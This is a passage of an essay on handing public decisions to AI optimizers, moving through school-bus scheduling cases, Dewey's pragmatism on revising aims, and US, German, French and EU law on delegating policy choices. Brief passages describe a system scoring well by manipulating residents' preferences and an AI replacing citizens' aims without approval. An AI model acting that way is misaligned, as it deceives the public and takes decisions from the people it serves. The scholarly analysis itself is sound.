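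Software scores a schedule by its contents, so a schedule that parents chose would get the same score as an identical one that the district imposed. A requirement that parents have a say therefore has to constrain the district rather than the schedule. The district could promise, for example, not to adopt any schedule until parents had seen a draft and their representatives had voted on it.

Constraints can conflict, just as voters' demands can. *Optimization Meets Participation*, a paper on drawing school zones, reports that imposing all the ideal constraints often leaves no possible plan, so someone has to choose which to relax. It might be reasonable to relax Wu's one-hour limit to 70 minutes, but nobody should relax the rule against framing innocent people. A city therefore has to tell its software which constraints are absolute and which are strong preferences that citizens or their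 representatives may relax.

### Constraints that people notice only when broken

People often don't know what they would refuse until someone proposes it. Before the plan came out, few Boston parents understood that later high school starts would mean earlier elementary starts, according to The Boston Globe's *Computers can solve your problem. You may not like the answer* (2018). Most parents had supported later starts for teenagers, but no one had asked them about a 7:15 start for six-year-olds, and they might not have thought to rule it out.

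Boston is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because parents' silence may show only that they were poorly informed. The district knew how the times were connected and could have told them. It announced the new times the day after the vote, so parents had no chance to object to a draft.

Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, who had worked on the Boston algorithm, drew a lesson from its failure when San Francisco asked for help in 2020. With Zhen Lian, they simplified their estimate of bus costs so the software could produce a schedule in tens of seconds instead of the 30 minutes it had taken in Boston. According to UVA Darden's *Optimization for School Schedules*, officials ticked boxes in a spreadsheet to add constraints and saw how each one changed the schedule. This let them find out what they disliked before a schedule took effect. San Francisco changed the times of all 133 of its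 schools in 2021 and saved more than $5 million a year, according to *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*.

*Surprise?* (2023), a student poster, reports survey results in which families' satisfaction with the new times averaged 3.26 out of 5, just above neutral, and 2.98 among African American families. San Francisco also had advantages that Boston lacked. A state law required later starts, and the pandemic had closed the schools, so families had already lost their routines. Officials ticked the boxes, so the project shows how officials can find their own constraints but not whether parents felt they had a say.

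AI agents could offer the same help to far more people. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) tested this on a small version of the San Francisco problem. Language models played parents, principals and other people affected, each with hidden preferences, and talked to an AI agent that proposed schedules. The conversations reached the best possible schedule for the simulated person 65% of the time. A single exchange did so 17% of the time, even when the simulated person tried to explain everything at the start. Real parents may be less patient, and each conversation served one person, while a district needs one schedule for everybody.

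Showing people a draft also favors those who would lose from it. A parent whose child would have to get up at six knows what is wrong with the plan, while a teenager who would have slept an extra hour may never hear about it. If every strong objection became a constraint, the existing schedule would usually survive, even though it put Black children in early classes at three times the rate of white children. The district would need to show people what they would gain too, and let elected representatives decide which objections should become constraints.

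The simulated parents had fixed preferences and needed help only to express them, whereas real parents may form their preferences while looking at the options, as Dewey thought people generally do.

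## The pragmatist objection that aims and means are worked out together

Many of the Boston parents who fought the new school times still wanted teenagers to get more sleep. They objected to the means, and a limit on how early any school could start might have satisfied them. John Dewey and other pragmatists, philosophers who judge ideas by what happens when people act on them, thought that working on the means can also change the aim. A city might set out to speed up its ambulances, learn that many calls come from old people who have fallen at home, and decide to prevent the falls instead. Adding a constraint on the ambulance service wouldn't account for this change, because the city now has a different aim.

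### Dewey's ends-in-view

Dewey called an aim an "end-in-view". In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he describes it as a result that people foresee and use to guide what they are doing now. It is provisional, and achieving it always leads to further activity. A sailor who reaches port then starts on whatever she came there to do, so reaching port becomes a means to something else.

Dewey also thought that a wish becomes an aim only when someone works out how to fulfill it. Many people must have dreamed of light without oil lamps, but it remained a dream until Thomas Edison studied how electricity produces light. If Dewey is right, the people who study means are often the first to see that a new aim is possible.

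They are also often the first to learn the drawbacks of pursuing an aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She could cross on a log, but it is narrow at one end and she has poor balance, so she decides the lake isn't worth the risk. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey argued that it is irrational to treat an end as fixed before finding out the drawbacks of the means and what else would follow from achieving the end.

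In the same book he retells a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside. They like the taste so much that they keep burning down houses to get more. They are ridiculous because they value the pork without considering what they destroy to get it.

But the story doesn't show that aims have to change. In Lamb's version, someone eventually learns to roast a pig without burning down a house, and everyone still wants pork. An AI system would also look for a method that spared the houses if its objective function included their cost. The woman at the ditch may also want the same things as before, to see the lake and to avoid breaking a leg, and have learned only that she can't safely have both. On this view, Dewey confuses an aim with the plan for achieving it. Citizens could still hand their aims to an AI system, as long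 as they listed everything they cared about and how much each thing mattered to them.

Dewey answers that nobody has a complete set of weights to hand over. In his example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man buying a suit usually cares more about price and durability than style, but he needs this suit for job interviews. He can't work out from his old priorities how much style should count now, partly because a better-paid job may change his tastes. This is a problem for software that infers a council's weights from its past choices, since the next choice may involve something the earlier ones did not.

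One could still say that the man has a deeper aim, such as a good career, which stays the same. *Pragmatism and the Reciprocity of Means and Ends* (2008), a post by the law professor Michael Dorf on the blog Dorf on Law, gives an example that is harder to explain away. Someone goes to law school wanting to negotiate music contracts and discovers a passion for criminal defense. She may not have had that passion before she studied law, in which case no earlier survey of her preferences could have found it.

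Dorf argues that aims stay fixed only if they take no effort to achieve, or if they are too abstract to guide anyone, like "promote human flourishing". This claim is too strong. A country may refuse to torture prisoners even when refusing has serious drawbacks, and its citizens may value that commitment because it doesn't depend on those drawbacks.

### Administrators who choose values and policies together

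A person who changes her aims usually bears most of the consequences herself, but when a city changes its aims, some residents gain and others lose, so it matters who takes part in the decision.

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), Charles Lindblom described how administrators revise aims. The textbook method was to rank one's values and then find the policy that served them best. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complex problem. He imagined an official who has to move tenants out of buildings due for demolition. She wants to empty the buildings quickly, find the tenants decent homes, avoid friction with their new neighbors, and persuade people instead of forcing them. She can't say in general how much persuasion she would give up for speed. But she can choose between two similar plans, one a little faster and the other a little gentler, and in choosing she also decides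 which value matters more in this case.

Lindblom also noticed that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on its aim. Liberals in Congress supported extending old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare system, while conservatives supported it because they wanted unions to demand fewer private pensions. If the law had needed to state a single aim for an AI system to pursue, the two sides might never have agreed.

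Software could give officials many more of these comparisons. Lindblom's account explains how people discover what they want, but his official makes the value judgments herself, so it doesn't show that citizens are in charge. AI is also changing the available means quickly, and the political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued against Lindblom in 1964 that small changes are enough only when current policies work reasonably well and neither the problems nor the available means are changing much.

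### Problems that nobody can state in advance

In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that some social problems are "wicked", meaning that people can't fully state them before working on solutions. A chess problem is clear before anyone solves it, but stating the problem of poverty requires deciding what causes it, and whoever does that begins to choose a solution. Someone who thinks people are poor because there are too few good jobs will try to change the economy, while someone who thinks they lack the skills for existing jobs will try to improve education.

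In *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles*, Hatipoğlu applies this idea to software that looks for welfare fraud. A British algorithm flagged about 200,000 housing benefit claims for review, but two thirds of the claims it referred as high-risk were legitimate. Hatipoğlu thinks these problems are wicked mainly because people disagree about values, such as protecting public money and treating claimants with dignity.

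Rittel and Webber's point about stating the problem is a stronger objection to the division of labor than disagreement is. Citizens who disagree about how hard to pursue fraud can vote on it, but they may be voting on the wrong question. Suppose officials investigated the overpayments and found that many claimants had misunderstood a form. The government would then need a better form, and a more accurate fraud detector would do little good.

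### Habermas's models and Richardson's agencies

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas distinguished three relationships between politicians and experts in an essay from the 1960s:

- **Decisionistic:** politicians choose the aims, and experts supply the means.
- **Technocratic:** experts work out what the situation requires, and politicians approve it.
- **Pragmatistic:** each corrects the other. Politicians revise their aims when they learn what is possible, and experts investigate what people need.

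Habermas credited Dewey with the pragmatist model and thought it was the only one that required democracy, because experts and politicians can't work out what people need without public discussion. In the decisionistic model, citizens mostly choose who will make the decisions.

Citizens who set aims for an AI system would have more influence than that, but the relationship would still be one-way. It could also become technocratic if the council relied on the system to work out which aims the city could afford. If nobody could check the answer, the council might do little more than approve it.

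Henry Richardson developed a version of the pragmatistic model for government agencies in *Democratic Autonomy* (2002). He thought officials would dominate citizens if they settled the aims of a vague law on their own, so he wanted agencies and citizens to reason about aims together. One method is negotiated rulemaking, in which an agency drafts a rule with representatives of the people the rule would affect.

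He had already criticized cost-benefit analysis in a 2000 article because it relies on preferences people had before they thought about the problem, and so can't take account of what they learn by thinking about it. An objective function that citizens approve once and never revisit has the same defect.

Negotiated rulemaking has been less impressive in practice. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese found in 1997 that it neither saved time nor reduced lawsuits. His study didn't test whether the participants came to understand their aims better, which is the benefit that matters most to Richardson's argument. The method also favors groups that are organized enough to send a representative.

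### The argument against fixed aims

Fixed-aim delegation is an arrangement in which citizens set an aim, an AI system chooses the means, and the system keeps pursuing the aim as first stated. The pragmatist argument against it has four premises:

1. Citizens often can't know what an aim is worth to them, or state it well, until they learn what pursuing it involves.
2. They learn this largely by working on the means, or by staying in touch with people who do.
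3. Fixed-aim delegation takes this work away from citizens and from the officials who answer to them.
4. People who can't revise their aims in light of what those aims involve don't fully govern themselves.

So citizens might not fully govern themselves even if the system achieved every aim they gave it. Christiano asks citizens to settle the trade-offs between their aims, but the first premise implies that they often can't do this in advance.

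Research on AI suggests that a badly stated aim can also be dangerous. People who write an objective function often mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will bring it about. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a simple example in which mixing the two even slightly makes a system perform badly when judged by what people really want. A city that rewards fast ambulances could make this mistake, since it presumably wants speed in order to save lives.

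Marklund and colleagues assume there is a true aim to recover. Dewey would doubt this, because he thought every aim was also a means to something further. If he was right, careful wording can't entirely separate aims from means, and the city has to be able to correct the aim later. Marklund and colleagues' example shows that a small mixture of the two can cause serious harm, but not that every mixture does.

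### Whether democratic learning is different in kind

The political scientists König and Wenzelburger (2021) argue in *Between technochauvinism and human‑centrism* that democracies and optimizing systems learn in fundamentally different ways. An optimizing system gets better at meeting a standard that someone has given it. Citizens in a democracy also learn what the standard should be, partly by reinterpreting old ideas. Attitudes to the roles of men and women, for instance, changed greatly over the last century. A system built to support families as most people understood them in 1920 might have become very good at helping wives stay at home.

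König and Wenzelburger think algorithms can help choose policy instruments when the aim is clear and stable and similar decisions come up often. Some Danish municipalities, for example, use them to predict where elderly people will need help. This position is close to the division of labor that Dewey's argument challenges, though they add that settled issues can become political again. Dewey would expect this to happen partly because of what people learn from using the instruments.

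AI has since made the difference in kind harder to defend. A language model can interpret a vague instruction, point out that a city has chosen the wrong aim, and suggest a better one. But if the model replaced the aim without the citizens' approval, they would have neither learned nor decided anything. They can have good reason to keep this decision for themselves even if AI could make it.

It is also unclear how to judge a system that helps people revise their aims, because it may influence the preferences they judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares several ways of scoring such a system. If designers score it by the preferences people end up with, it can score best by manipulating people. An ambulance system, for example, might persuade residents that a 20-minute wait is reasonable. If designers score it by the preferences people would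 have developed without it, they give up on AI helping people improve their preferences.

The paper also proposes a stricter test, under which a system must do no worse than inaction when judged by each of the preferences in question. This would protect citizens from some manipulation, but it might block reforms that people oppose at first and later come to value.

### Reviewing aims on a schedule

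A defender of the division of labor can accept that aims change and propose that citizens review them regularly. The council might let its ambulance target expire every two years unless members vote to renew it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give a mathematical argument for updating aims. In their model, the objective function includes only some of the features of the world that people care about. Under certain conditions, a system that keeps optimizing such a function makes people worse off without limit. A simple case would be an ambulance service that kept improving its speed at the expense of everything else. Letting people update the function over time can produce better results.

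This is good support for reviews, but the model is about people who have left out some of what they want. Dewey was also concerned with people who don't yet know what they want. They may need to reconsider the whole purpose of the service, and reviewing only whether ambulances met the target won't prompt them to.

Reviews can also become a chore. Colorado passed a law in 1976 under which state agencies would expire unless the legislature renewed them. Dozens of states followed, but several later repealed or suspended their laws. And a scheduled review can come too late. Rittel and Webber pointed out that a city can't build a highway to see how it works and then put everything back as it was. The council should therefore review an aim before any step that would be hard to reverse, as well as on fixed dates.

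### Showing citizens the costs before they vote

AI could also help citizens learn about the means before they commit to an aim, a kind of help few voters have ever had. Before voting on faster ambulances, residents could ask what a two-minute improvement would cost, which neighborhoods would benefit, and how many falls the same money might prevent.

Dewey's own theory supports this reply. He described deliberation as a thought experiment in which people imagine acting on a plan before they try it. The woman at the ditch can change her mind without falling off the log, and a resident can learn that an aim is too expensive without scheduling an ambulance. This weakens the second premise of the pragmatist argument.

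But people can't learn from a forecast everything they would learn from experience. The law student might have read an accurate description of criminal defense work and still not known that she would love it. A forecast also covers only the options someone thought to include, so residents who asked about faster ambulances might never see a plan to prevent falls.

In *Aims in Education*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, Dewey warned that in an unequal society, some people have aims dictated to them that serve others' purposes. A vote among three aims chosen by a ministry could have this effect, even if the AI works out the costs of each aim accurately. To avoid this, citizens would need to be able to add their own aims and have the AI work out the costs of those too.

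### Who would notice that an aim had gone wrong

Suppose the city's ambulances now arrive quickly, and one crew has visited the same woman four times this month because she keeps falling on her stairs. The software records these visits as four fast responses, but the paramedic who helps her up can see that she needs a handrail.

If AI schedules the ambulances but people still drive them, the city hasn't lost this knowledge. It would lose more if AI also took the calls, assessed the callers and wrote the reports, because fewer people would see a pattern across many cases. The woman knows something is wrong, but she may not know that hundreds of others have the same problem or that the city could spend its money differently.

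An AI system could find the pattern faster than any paramedic. The city could instruct it to look for evidence that the aim is mistaken and to report repeated falls even when response times are excellent. But the council would still have to judge whether the system was right. If nobody on the council or its staff had worked on ambulances for ten years, they might accept a bad proposal or dismiss a good one.

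The pragmatist objection therefore defeats a rigid division of labor, in which citizens state an aim and then leave everything to the system. But Dewey's argument leaves room for specialists, as long as what they learn reaches people who can change the aim. The objection is also weaker where working out the means is unlikely to change the aim. Using AI to plan snowplow routes probably won't lead citizens to want something other than clear roads, but using it to run a new welfare program may well change their minds about what the program is for.

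A more flexible arrangement also has dangers. Frequent changes make it hard for people to plan their lives, and a majority could describe breaking a promise to a minority as learning from experience. The city should therefore make constraints that protect basic rights harder to revise than a target for ambulances.

The city should also keep some people working on the means. Dispatchers could handle some of the calls themselves, and council members could spend a day with an ambulance crew before each review. The city would save less money, but it would have people who could tell it about the handrail.

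## What a legislature must decide itself

Even when a city keeps its own staff working on the means, its elected council may have given them decisions it had no right to delegate. Courts were working out which decisions a legislature must make itself long before anyone thought of giving them to AI.

Suppose a legislature tells its welfare agency to "reduce overpayments fairly" and gives no other instruction. The head of the agency lets an AI system choose which claimants to investigate and when to demand money back. The legislature has delegated power to the agency, the agency has subdelegated some of it to software, and the private company that built the software chose its weights and threshold. The law treats these three steps differently, so a court could approve one and object to another.

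### The intelligible-principle test

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give that power away, but it may leave an agency some discretion in carrying out a law. Courts distinguish the two with a test from *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). Congress had let the president adjust tariffs to offset the difference between American and foreign production costs. An importer of barium dioxide, charged a duty of six cents a pound instead of four, argued that the law gave away Congress's power to tax. The justices upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

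That principle was nearly a formula, and software could have applied it once someone had defined the costs. The justices later accepted much vaguer principles, upholding laws that told agencies to act in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to stop companies from distributing voting power "unfairly or inequitably". They have found only two laws without an intelligible principle, both in 1935, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). One let the president ban shipments of certain oil but gave no criterion for doing so. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy.

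In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the US Supreme Court upheld Congress's instruction to the Environmental Protection Agency to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". Some pollutants have no known safe level, so any limit above zero allows some illness. A lower court had wanted a criterion for how much harm was too much, but the justices held that Congress didn't have to supply one. An agency that decides how much harm is too much makes the same kind of value judgment as someone who sets a threshold in software.

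*Gundy v. United States* (2019) put this tolerance in doubt. Congress had let the attorney general decide how a registration law applied to people convicted of sex offenses before the law passed. Four justices upheld the law by reading it as an order to register these people as soon as feasible. Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote but said he was willing to reconsider the Court's approach. Neil Gorsuch and two other justices dissented because they wanted Congress to make the policy decisions itself and leave others to fill in details and find facts.

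### The charge on phone bills

The Supreme Court had a chance to tighten the test in *Consumers' Research*. In 1996 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies to subsidize service for rural areas, people with low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter, the FCC divides the program's expected spending by the companies' expected revenue, and each company pays that percentage of its own revenue. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that Congress had given away the power to tax without setting a rate or a cap.

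On June 27, 2025, the justices upheld the program by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor, because the FCC may not collect more than the program needs. Congress had also limited the program to services that are essential, affordable and already in wide use. She didn't think a number would have been a better limit, because a law that let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion would not constrain it.

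Kagan acknowledged that the FCC might have to choose between making a service cheaper and offering it to more people, a choice that would be a weight in an objective function. She saw no constitutional problem in leaving that choice to the agency.

Gorsuch dissented again, joined by Alito and Clarence Thomas. He pointed out that the charge had risen from less than 4% of the relevant revenue in 1998 to nearly 37%, although Congress hadn't changed the law. He conceded that part of the rise came from shrinking phone revenue. He complained that Congress had listed competing goods without saying how to weigh them, and compared weighing them to asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. If his view prevailed, Congress would probably have to do more than name the values it wanted an AI system to balance. But Chief Justice John Roberts, who had joined his dissent in *Gundy*, voted with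 Kagan this time.

### Major questions

The major questions doctrine limits agencies differently, by requiring an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance to show that Congress clearly authorized it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on an old provision of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. Six justices held that such a large change needed clearer authority. Congress had plainly wanted less pollution, so the dispute was about the means.

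Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, suggests that the major questions doctrine helps explain why the justices left the intelligible-principle test alone. They had already reduced agencies' power in other ways, including the 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, which ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Caputo sees the major questions doctrine as a way of making Congress answer for large policy choices.

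The major questions doctrine could stop an agency from using AI to redesign the benefits system under a law about overpayments. It is less likely to apply to a threshold that looks like a technical setting, even one that affects many people. Small updates could also add up to a major change without any one of them raising a major question.

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) offers these American doctrines as models for using AI to help regulate AI. An AI system could propose the threshold at which a company must test a model for dangers, if it had clear guidance and an accountable person made the final decision. Some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might need much closer human control. This advice on how to delegate well goes further than the nondelegation doctrine, which courts use to strike down only the worst delegations.

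### Whether an objective function is an intelligible principle

Coglianese and Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that AI fits the nondelegation doctrine unusually well. A machine-learning system can't work without an objective function, which is a goal defined in measurable terms. If "the public interest" is clear enough for the courts, such a goal must be too. In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2017), they wrote that objective functions would "certainly satisfy" the doctrine's test.

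In one hypothetical, the federal workplace-safety agency uses a simulation to choose a regulation. Agency officials write several possible rules and set a goal. The simulation predicts how profit-seeking employers would respond to each rule, and the system picks the one that scores best on that goal.

But the doctrine requires Congress to supply the principle, and in this example the agency supplies it. Coglianese and Lehr avoid this difficulty in their main argument by assuming that Congress has authorized the use of AI and stated a suitable goal, though they admit that agencies are more likely to adopt AI under ordinary laws that never mention it. In *Whitman*, the lower court had invited the EPA to save the law by adopting a narrower interpretation. The Supreme Court rejected this because an agency can't cure an unlawful delegation by limiting its own power. For the same reason, an agency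 can't rescue a law that gives no guidance by writing precise code. If the law does give enough guidance, it is valid with or without an objective function.

Their argument also relies on the technology of 2017. They wrote that algorithms don't set their own objective functions and couldn't write a regulation's content from scratch. An AI agent can now draft a regulation from a typed request and choose its own proxy and weights. Congress can still give the agent a clear goal, but we can no longer assume that an official specified the rest.

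In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) trace the legitimacy of agencies to a belief in their expertise, which is why legislatures give them so much power. If the welfare agency's staff can't judge the software, the agency has lost part of its claim to that power. An agency that tests its software thoroughly might strengthen its claim. Either way, a court applying the intelligible-principle test would look at what Congress wrote, not at the staff's expertise.

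### Passing the power to software or a vendor

Laws often give a power to a specific official, such as "the Secretary". Coglianese and Lehr think the Secretary may use AI as she may use assistants or a thermometer, because she can always overrule the result. They expected courts to defer to an agency that interpreted its law as permitting AI, but warned that the rules on deference might change. After *Loper Bright*, a court would have to decide for itself whether Congress wanted the Secretary to make the decision personally.

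An additional rule applies when a legislature delegates power to private companies. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors, calling this "delegation in its most obnoxious form". In 1940 it upheld a revised law that let boards of coal companies propose minimum prices, which a government agency had to approve, reject or change.

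A private nonprofit company helps the FCC calculate the phone charge by adding up the revenue that carriers expect and predicting what the program will cost. Under the FCC's rules, the company may not make policy, and it must ask the FCC what to do when a rule is unclear. The FCC reviews the company's figures before setting the charge. Consumers' Research objected that the FCC merely rubber-stamped them. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that it doesn't matter how often the FCC corrects the figures as long as they can't take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given". It added that corrections might be rare because the two had already discussed the figures informally, or because the company's task was so narrow.

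That reasoning would make human review of AI easy to defend. An agency could accept every recommendation, as the Polish clerks nearly did, and its approval would still count as human review. The federal hiring guidance is much stricter because it requires officials to reach an independent conclusion.

It is less clear whether a vendor may choose weights. The FCC's company mostly supplies what Simon called factual premises. If that is why the arrangement was lawful, a vendor that decides how bad it is to accuse an innocent claimant has gone too far. But the coal boards proposed prices, which is clearly policy, and the justices approved because an agency had the last word. So a vendor can probably suggest any weight, provided the agency adopts it. An agency that doesn't know the software contains a weight is in a weaker position, because it is hard to approve a choice it doesn't know about.

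Coglianese and Lehr think courts would worry less about delegation to machines than to private companies, because machines have no interests of their own, officials keep ultimate control, and the software only measures things. In a case they cite, the FCC used a private company's audience figures to decide who could own radio stations. The court found no improper delegation because the FCC still decided what was in the public interest.

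The comparison with a thermometer works for a system that predicts which payments are wrong, but not for one that chooses its own threshold, because a thermometer doesn't decide how warm fish may get before it becomes unsafe to eat. If the welfare agency paid the vendor a share of the money it recovered, the vendor would have a reason to prefer a low threshold. Coglianese and Lehr also admit that officials may not be able to check a fast system before it acts and might have to correct it afterwards. By then, a claimant might already have repaid money she didn't owe.

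### Cuéllar's worries about cyberdelegation

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the California Supreme Court, used the word "cyberdelegation" for government reliance on computer programs to make decisions. In The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for Cyberdelegation and Its Risks* (2016), he warned that people who agree on a general goal often disagree about how to pursue it. Economic sanctions, for example, are meant to change another country's behavior, but applying them involves political trade-offs. A program's method of analysis can settle those trade-offs without anyone noticing. He also feared that responsibility would be spread between an agency's leaders and the people or machines that designed the software.

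*Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy* (The Regulatory Review, 2016) considers a program for freezing the assets of suspicious organizations. If Congress has set the level of suspicion required for a freeze, an algorithm that keeps adjusting that level in response to new information replaces Congress's threshold with its own. The article calls for specific officials to be accountable for decisions and to show that they recognized the risks of relying on tools they didn't fully understand. Requiring officials to show this would be a considerable change, because American courts generally refuse to examine how an official reached a decision.

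Coglianese and Lehr answer the worry about responsibility by arguing that some official chose to use the system and can turn it off. That official can be blamed, but may never have seen the trade-offs. Making officials write the trade-offs into the objective function, where others can read them, partly addresses the worry that they are hidden.

The moving threshold is easier to deal with, at least in law. An agency that ignores a threshold set by Congress is breaking the law, and a court can stop it if the people affected can find out what the software did. But the overpayments law sets no threshold, so the software could change the one it uses every night without contradicting it.

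### Germany's essential-matters principle

German constitutional law requires more of the legislature. Officials may interfere with people's rights only when a statute allows it, and under the essential-matters principle parliament must make the crucial decisions itself, especially when basic rights are at stake. A paper by the Bundestag's research service connects this idea to Article 80(1) of the constitution, which says that a statute letting the government issue regulations must specify the content, purpose and scope of that power.

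*Kalkar Case 1* (1978), a decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, shows how much parliament may still leave to others. The owner of a farm within a mile of a planned fast breeder reactor challenged its license, and a lower court thought parliament should have written more specific criteria for such reactors. The constitutional court disagreed. It held that only parliament could decide whether Germany should have nuclear power, and that parliament had done so in the Atomic Energy Act. But the Act could require the precautions that current science made necessary and let the executive decide how much of the remaining risk was acceptable. The court reasoned that rigid safety rules would soon have been out of date and might have protected people less.

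So even in Germany, officials may set a threshold that affects people's lives. But they had more guidance than the officials in the overpayments example, because the Act required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and the worse the potential harm, the lower it had to be. "Fairly" gives no such direction, because taxpayers and wrongly accused claimants can both appeal to it. The judges in *Kalkar* added that parliament may have to reconsider a decision when unforeseen developments cast doubt on it, which could matter a lot for laws that officials now carry out with AI.

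The principle was stricter for police software. In 2017 the state of Hesse bought a system from the American company Palantir that links separate police databases and searches them for connections. A 2018 state law authorized it, and the police came to use it in about 14,000 cases a year, mostly to prevent future crimes. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 February 2023* (2023) found the clause on preventing crimes unconstitutional, along with a similar one in Hamburg. Automated analysis can reveal things about people that the separate records do not, so it interferes further with their rights. A law may allow serious interference only where there is at least an identifiable danger to something particularly important.

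The judges also held that the legislature itself must set the basic limits on what data the police may use and how they may analyze it. It may leave more detailed rules to the authorities, but the authorities must state their criteria in general terms, document what they do and publish their decisions. The judges didn't decide which safeguards a self-learning system needs, because the complainants hadn't argued that point well enough.

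On this reasoning, "reduce overpayments fairly" would be a poor legal basis for large-scale searches of claimants' data. The legislature would have to limit the methods and say which data the agency may combine. The ruling doesn't require the legislature to choose each weight, but the agency would have to publish general criteria, and a vendor's secret settings would presumably not be enough.

### Section 35a and the official who decides

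German law has a separate rule about who makes individual decisions. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets a machine issue an administrative decision with no human involvement only if a legal provision permits it and the decision leaves no discretion or room for judgment. The second condition could allow a machine to issue a parking permit available to everyone on a street, but not to decide whether recovering money from a particular claimant would be fair.

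Section 35a applies only to full automation, so an agency can avoid it by having an official make the final decision on the software's advice. It is also an ordinary statute, so parliament can make exceptions. Social benefits come under a different law, which allows full automation when nothing about a case needs an official's attention. Section 35a therefore wouldn't protect most people accused of receiving an overpayment.

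Section 35a could still have a useful side effect. A legislature that wants to automate decisions under it must first remove the discretion, which means settling more of the policy in advance. But an agency might try to remove the discretion itself by writing internal guidelines that leave nothing open, and then officials would choose the weights instead of the legislature.

### Algorithms that revise their own rules

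France allows more automation but tries to stop algorithms from changing the rules they apply. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, considered a law that let public bodies base some individual decisions entirely on an algorithm. Senators had argued that self-learning algorithms would end up making rules in place of the administration. The Council upheld the law because the algorithm could apply only rules and criteria that the responsible body had defined in advance.

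It also attached the condition that the body must understand and control the algorithm well enough to explain to a person, in detail, how the algorithm treated her case. An algorithm that can revise the rules it applies without the body's control and approval therefore cannot be the sole basis of an individual decision.

Under this ruling, a French agency could let software demand repayments automatically if officials had fixed the criteria, but not if the model retrained itself every night and started using new criteria. A general-purpose AI agent is a harder case because it might never formally revise a rule, but if it decides what "fairly" means as it goes along, nobody has defined the criteria in advance. Caputo's proposed trigger for new legal process has a similar purpose, but it would also cover updates that officials had approved.

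The ruling gives parliament little control. The responsible body may choose the criteria and approve the changes, and the restriction doesn't apply if an official uses the algorithm only as advice.

### Article 290 and *Meroni*

The European Union comes closest to having a rule about weights. Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a law may let the European Commission supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of that law. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power, and the legislature must decide the essential elements itself.

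The EU's Court of Justice explained what "essential" means in a 2012 case about an older procedure that relied on the same distinction. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, had adopted rules for sea border patrols as if they were technical details. The rules covered stopping and searching ships and returning the people on board. The judges annulled them because giving border guards such powers meant weighing conflicting interests, which was a political choice for the legislature. Deciding how many wrong accusations to accept to recover more money also means weighing conflicting interests. So if the overpayments were EU farm subsidies, the legislature might well have to settle the main trade-off.

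*Meroni* (1958) limits the powers EU institutions may delegate to other bodies. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy on scrap metal to subsidize imports. An Italian steelmaker called Meroni challenged its bill and won. The judges held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it can supervise their use against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion, because the delegate's choices would then replace the institution's. The judges noted that the treaty's objectives could conflict and that reconciling them involved difficult choices.

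The judges have since read *Meroni* more generously. In 2014 they let an EU agency ban certain kinds of financial speculation in emergencies, because the law specified when it could act and what it had to consider. Neither case was about software, but the vendor of an AI system is at least as much of an outsider as the scrap-metal bodies were. An EU institution could probably let a vendor build the system, but would probably have to choose the system's weights itself.

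### Control over weights or over signatures

The table applies each rule to the law that tells an agency only to "reduce overpayments fairly".

| Rule | What it would require | Limit on the choice of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible principle (US) | A general policy and boundaries, which "fairly" probably provides if the rest of benefits law gives it context | Almost none |
| Major questions (US) | Clear authority for a very large change | Only on the largest choices |
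| Private nondelegation (US) | Agency approval of the vendor's choices | None, if the agency approves |
| Essential-matters principle (Germany) | Basic limits on data and methods, set by the legislature | Partial |
| Section 35a (Germany) | An official's decision wherever there is discretion, outside areas with their own rules | None |
| 2018 ruling (France) | Criteria fixed in advance, and official approval of changes, if the algorithm decides alone | None on officials |
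| Article 290 (EU) | Essential trade-offs settled by the legislature | Strong |
| *Meroni* (EU) | No wide discretion for outside bodies | Strong on outsiders, none on the institution itself |

Rules about who signs have some value because they give citizens someone to blame and sometimes persuade. But an official can satisfy most of them by approving weights she doesn't understand. An agency could comply with all three US rules while a vendor's engineer decided, in practice, how many innocent people would receive demands for money.

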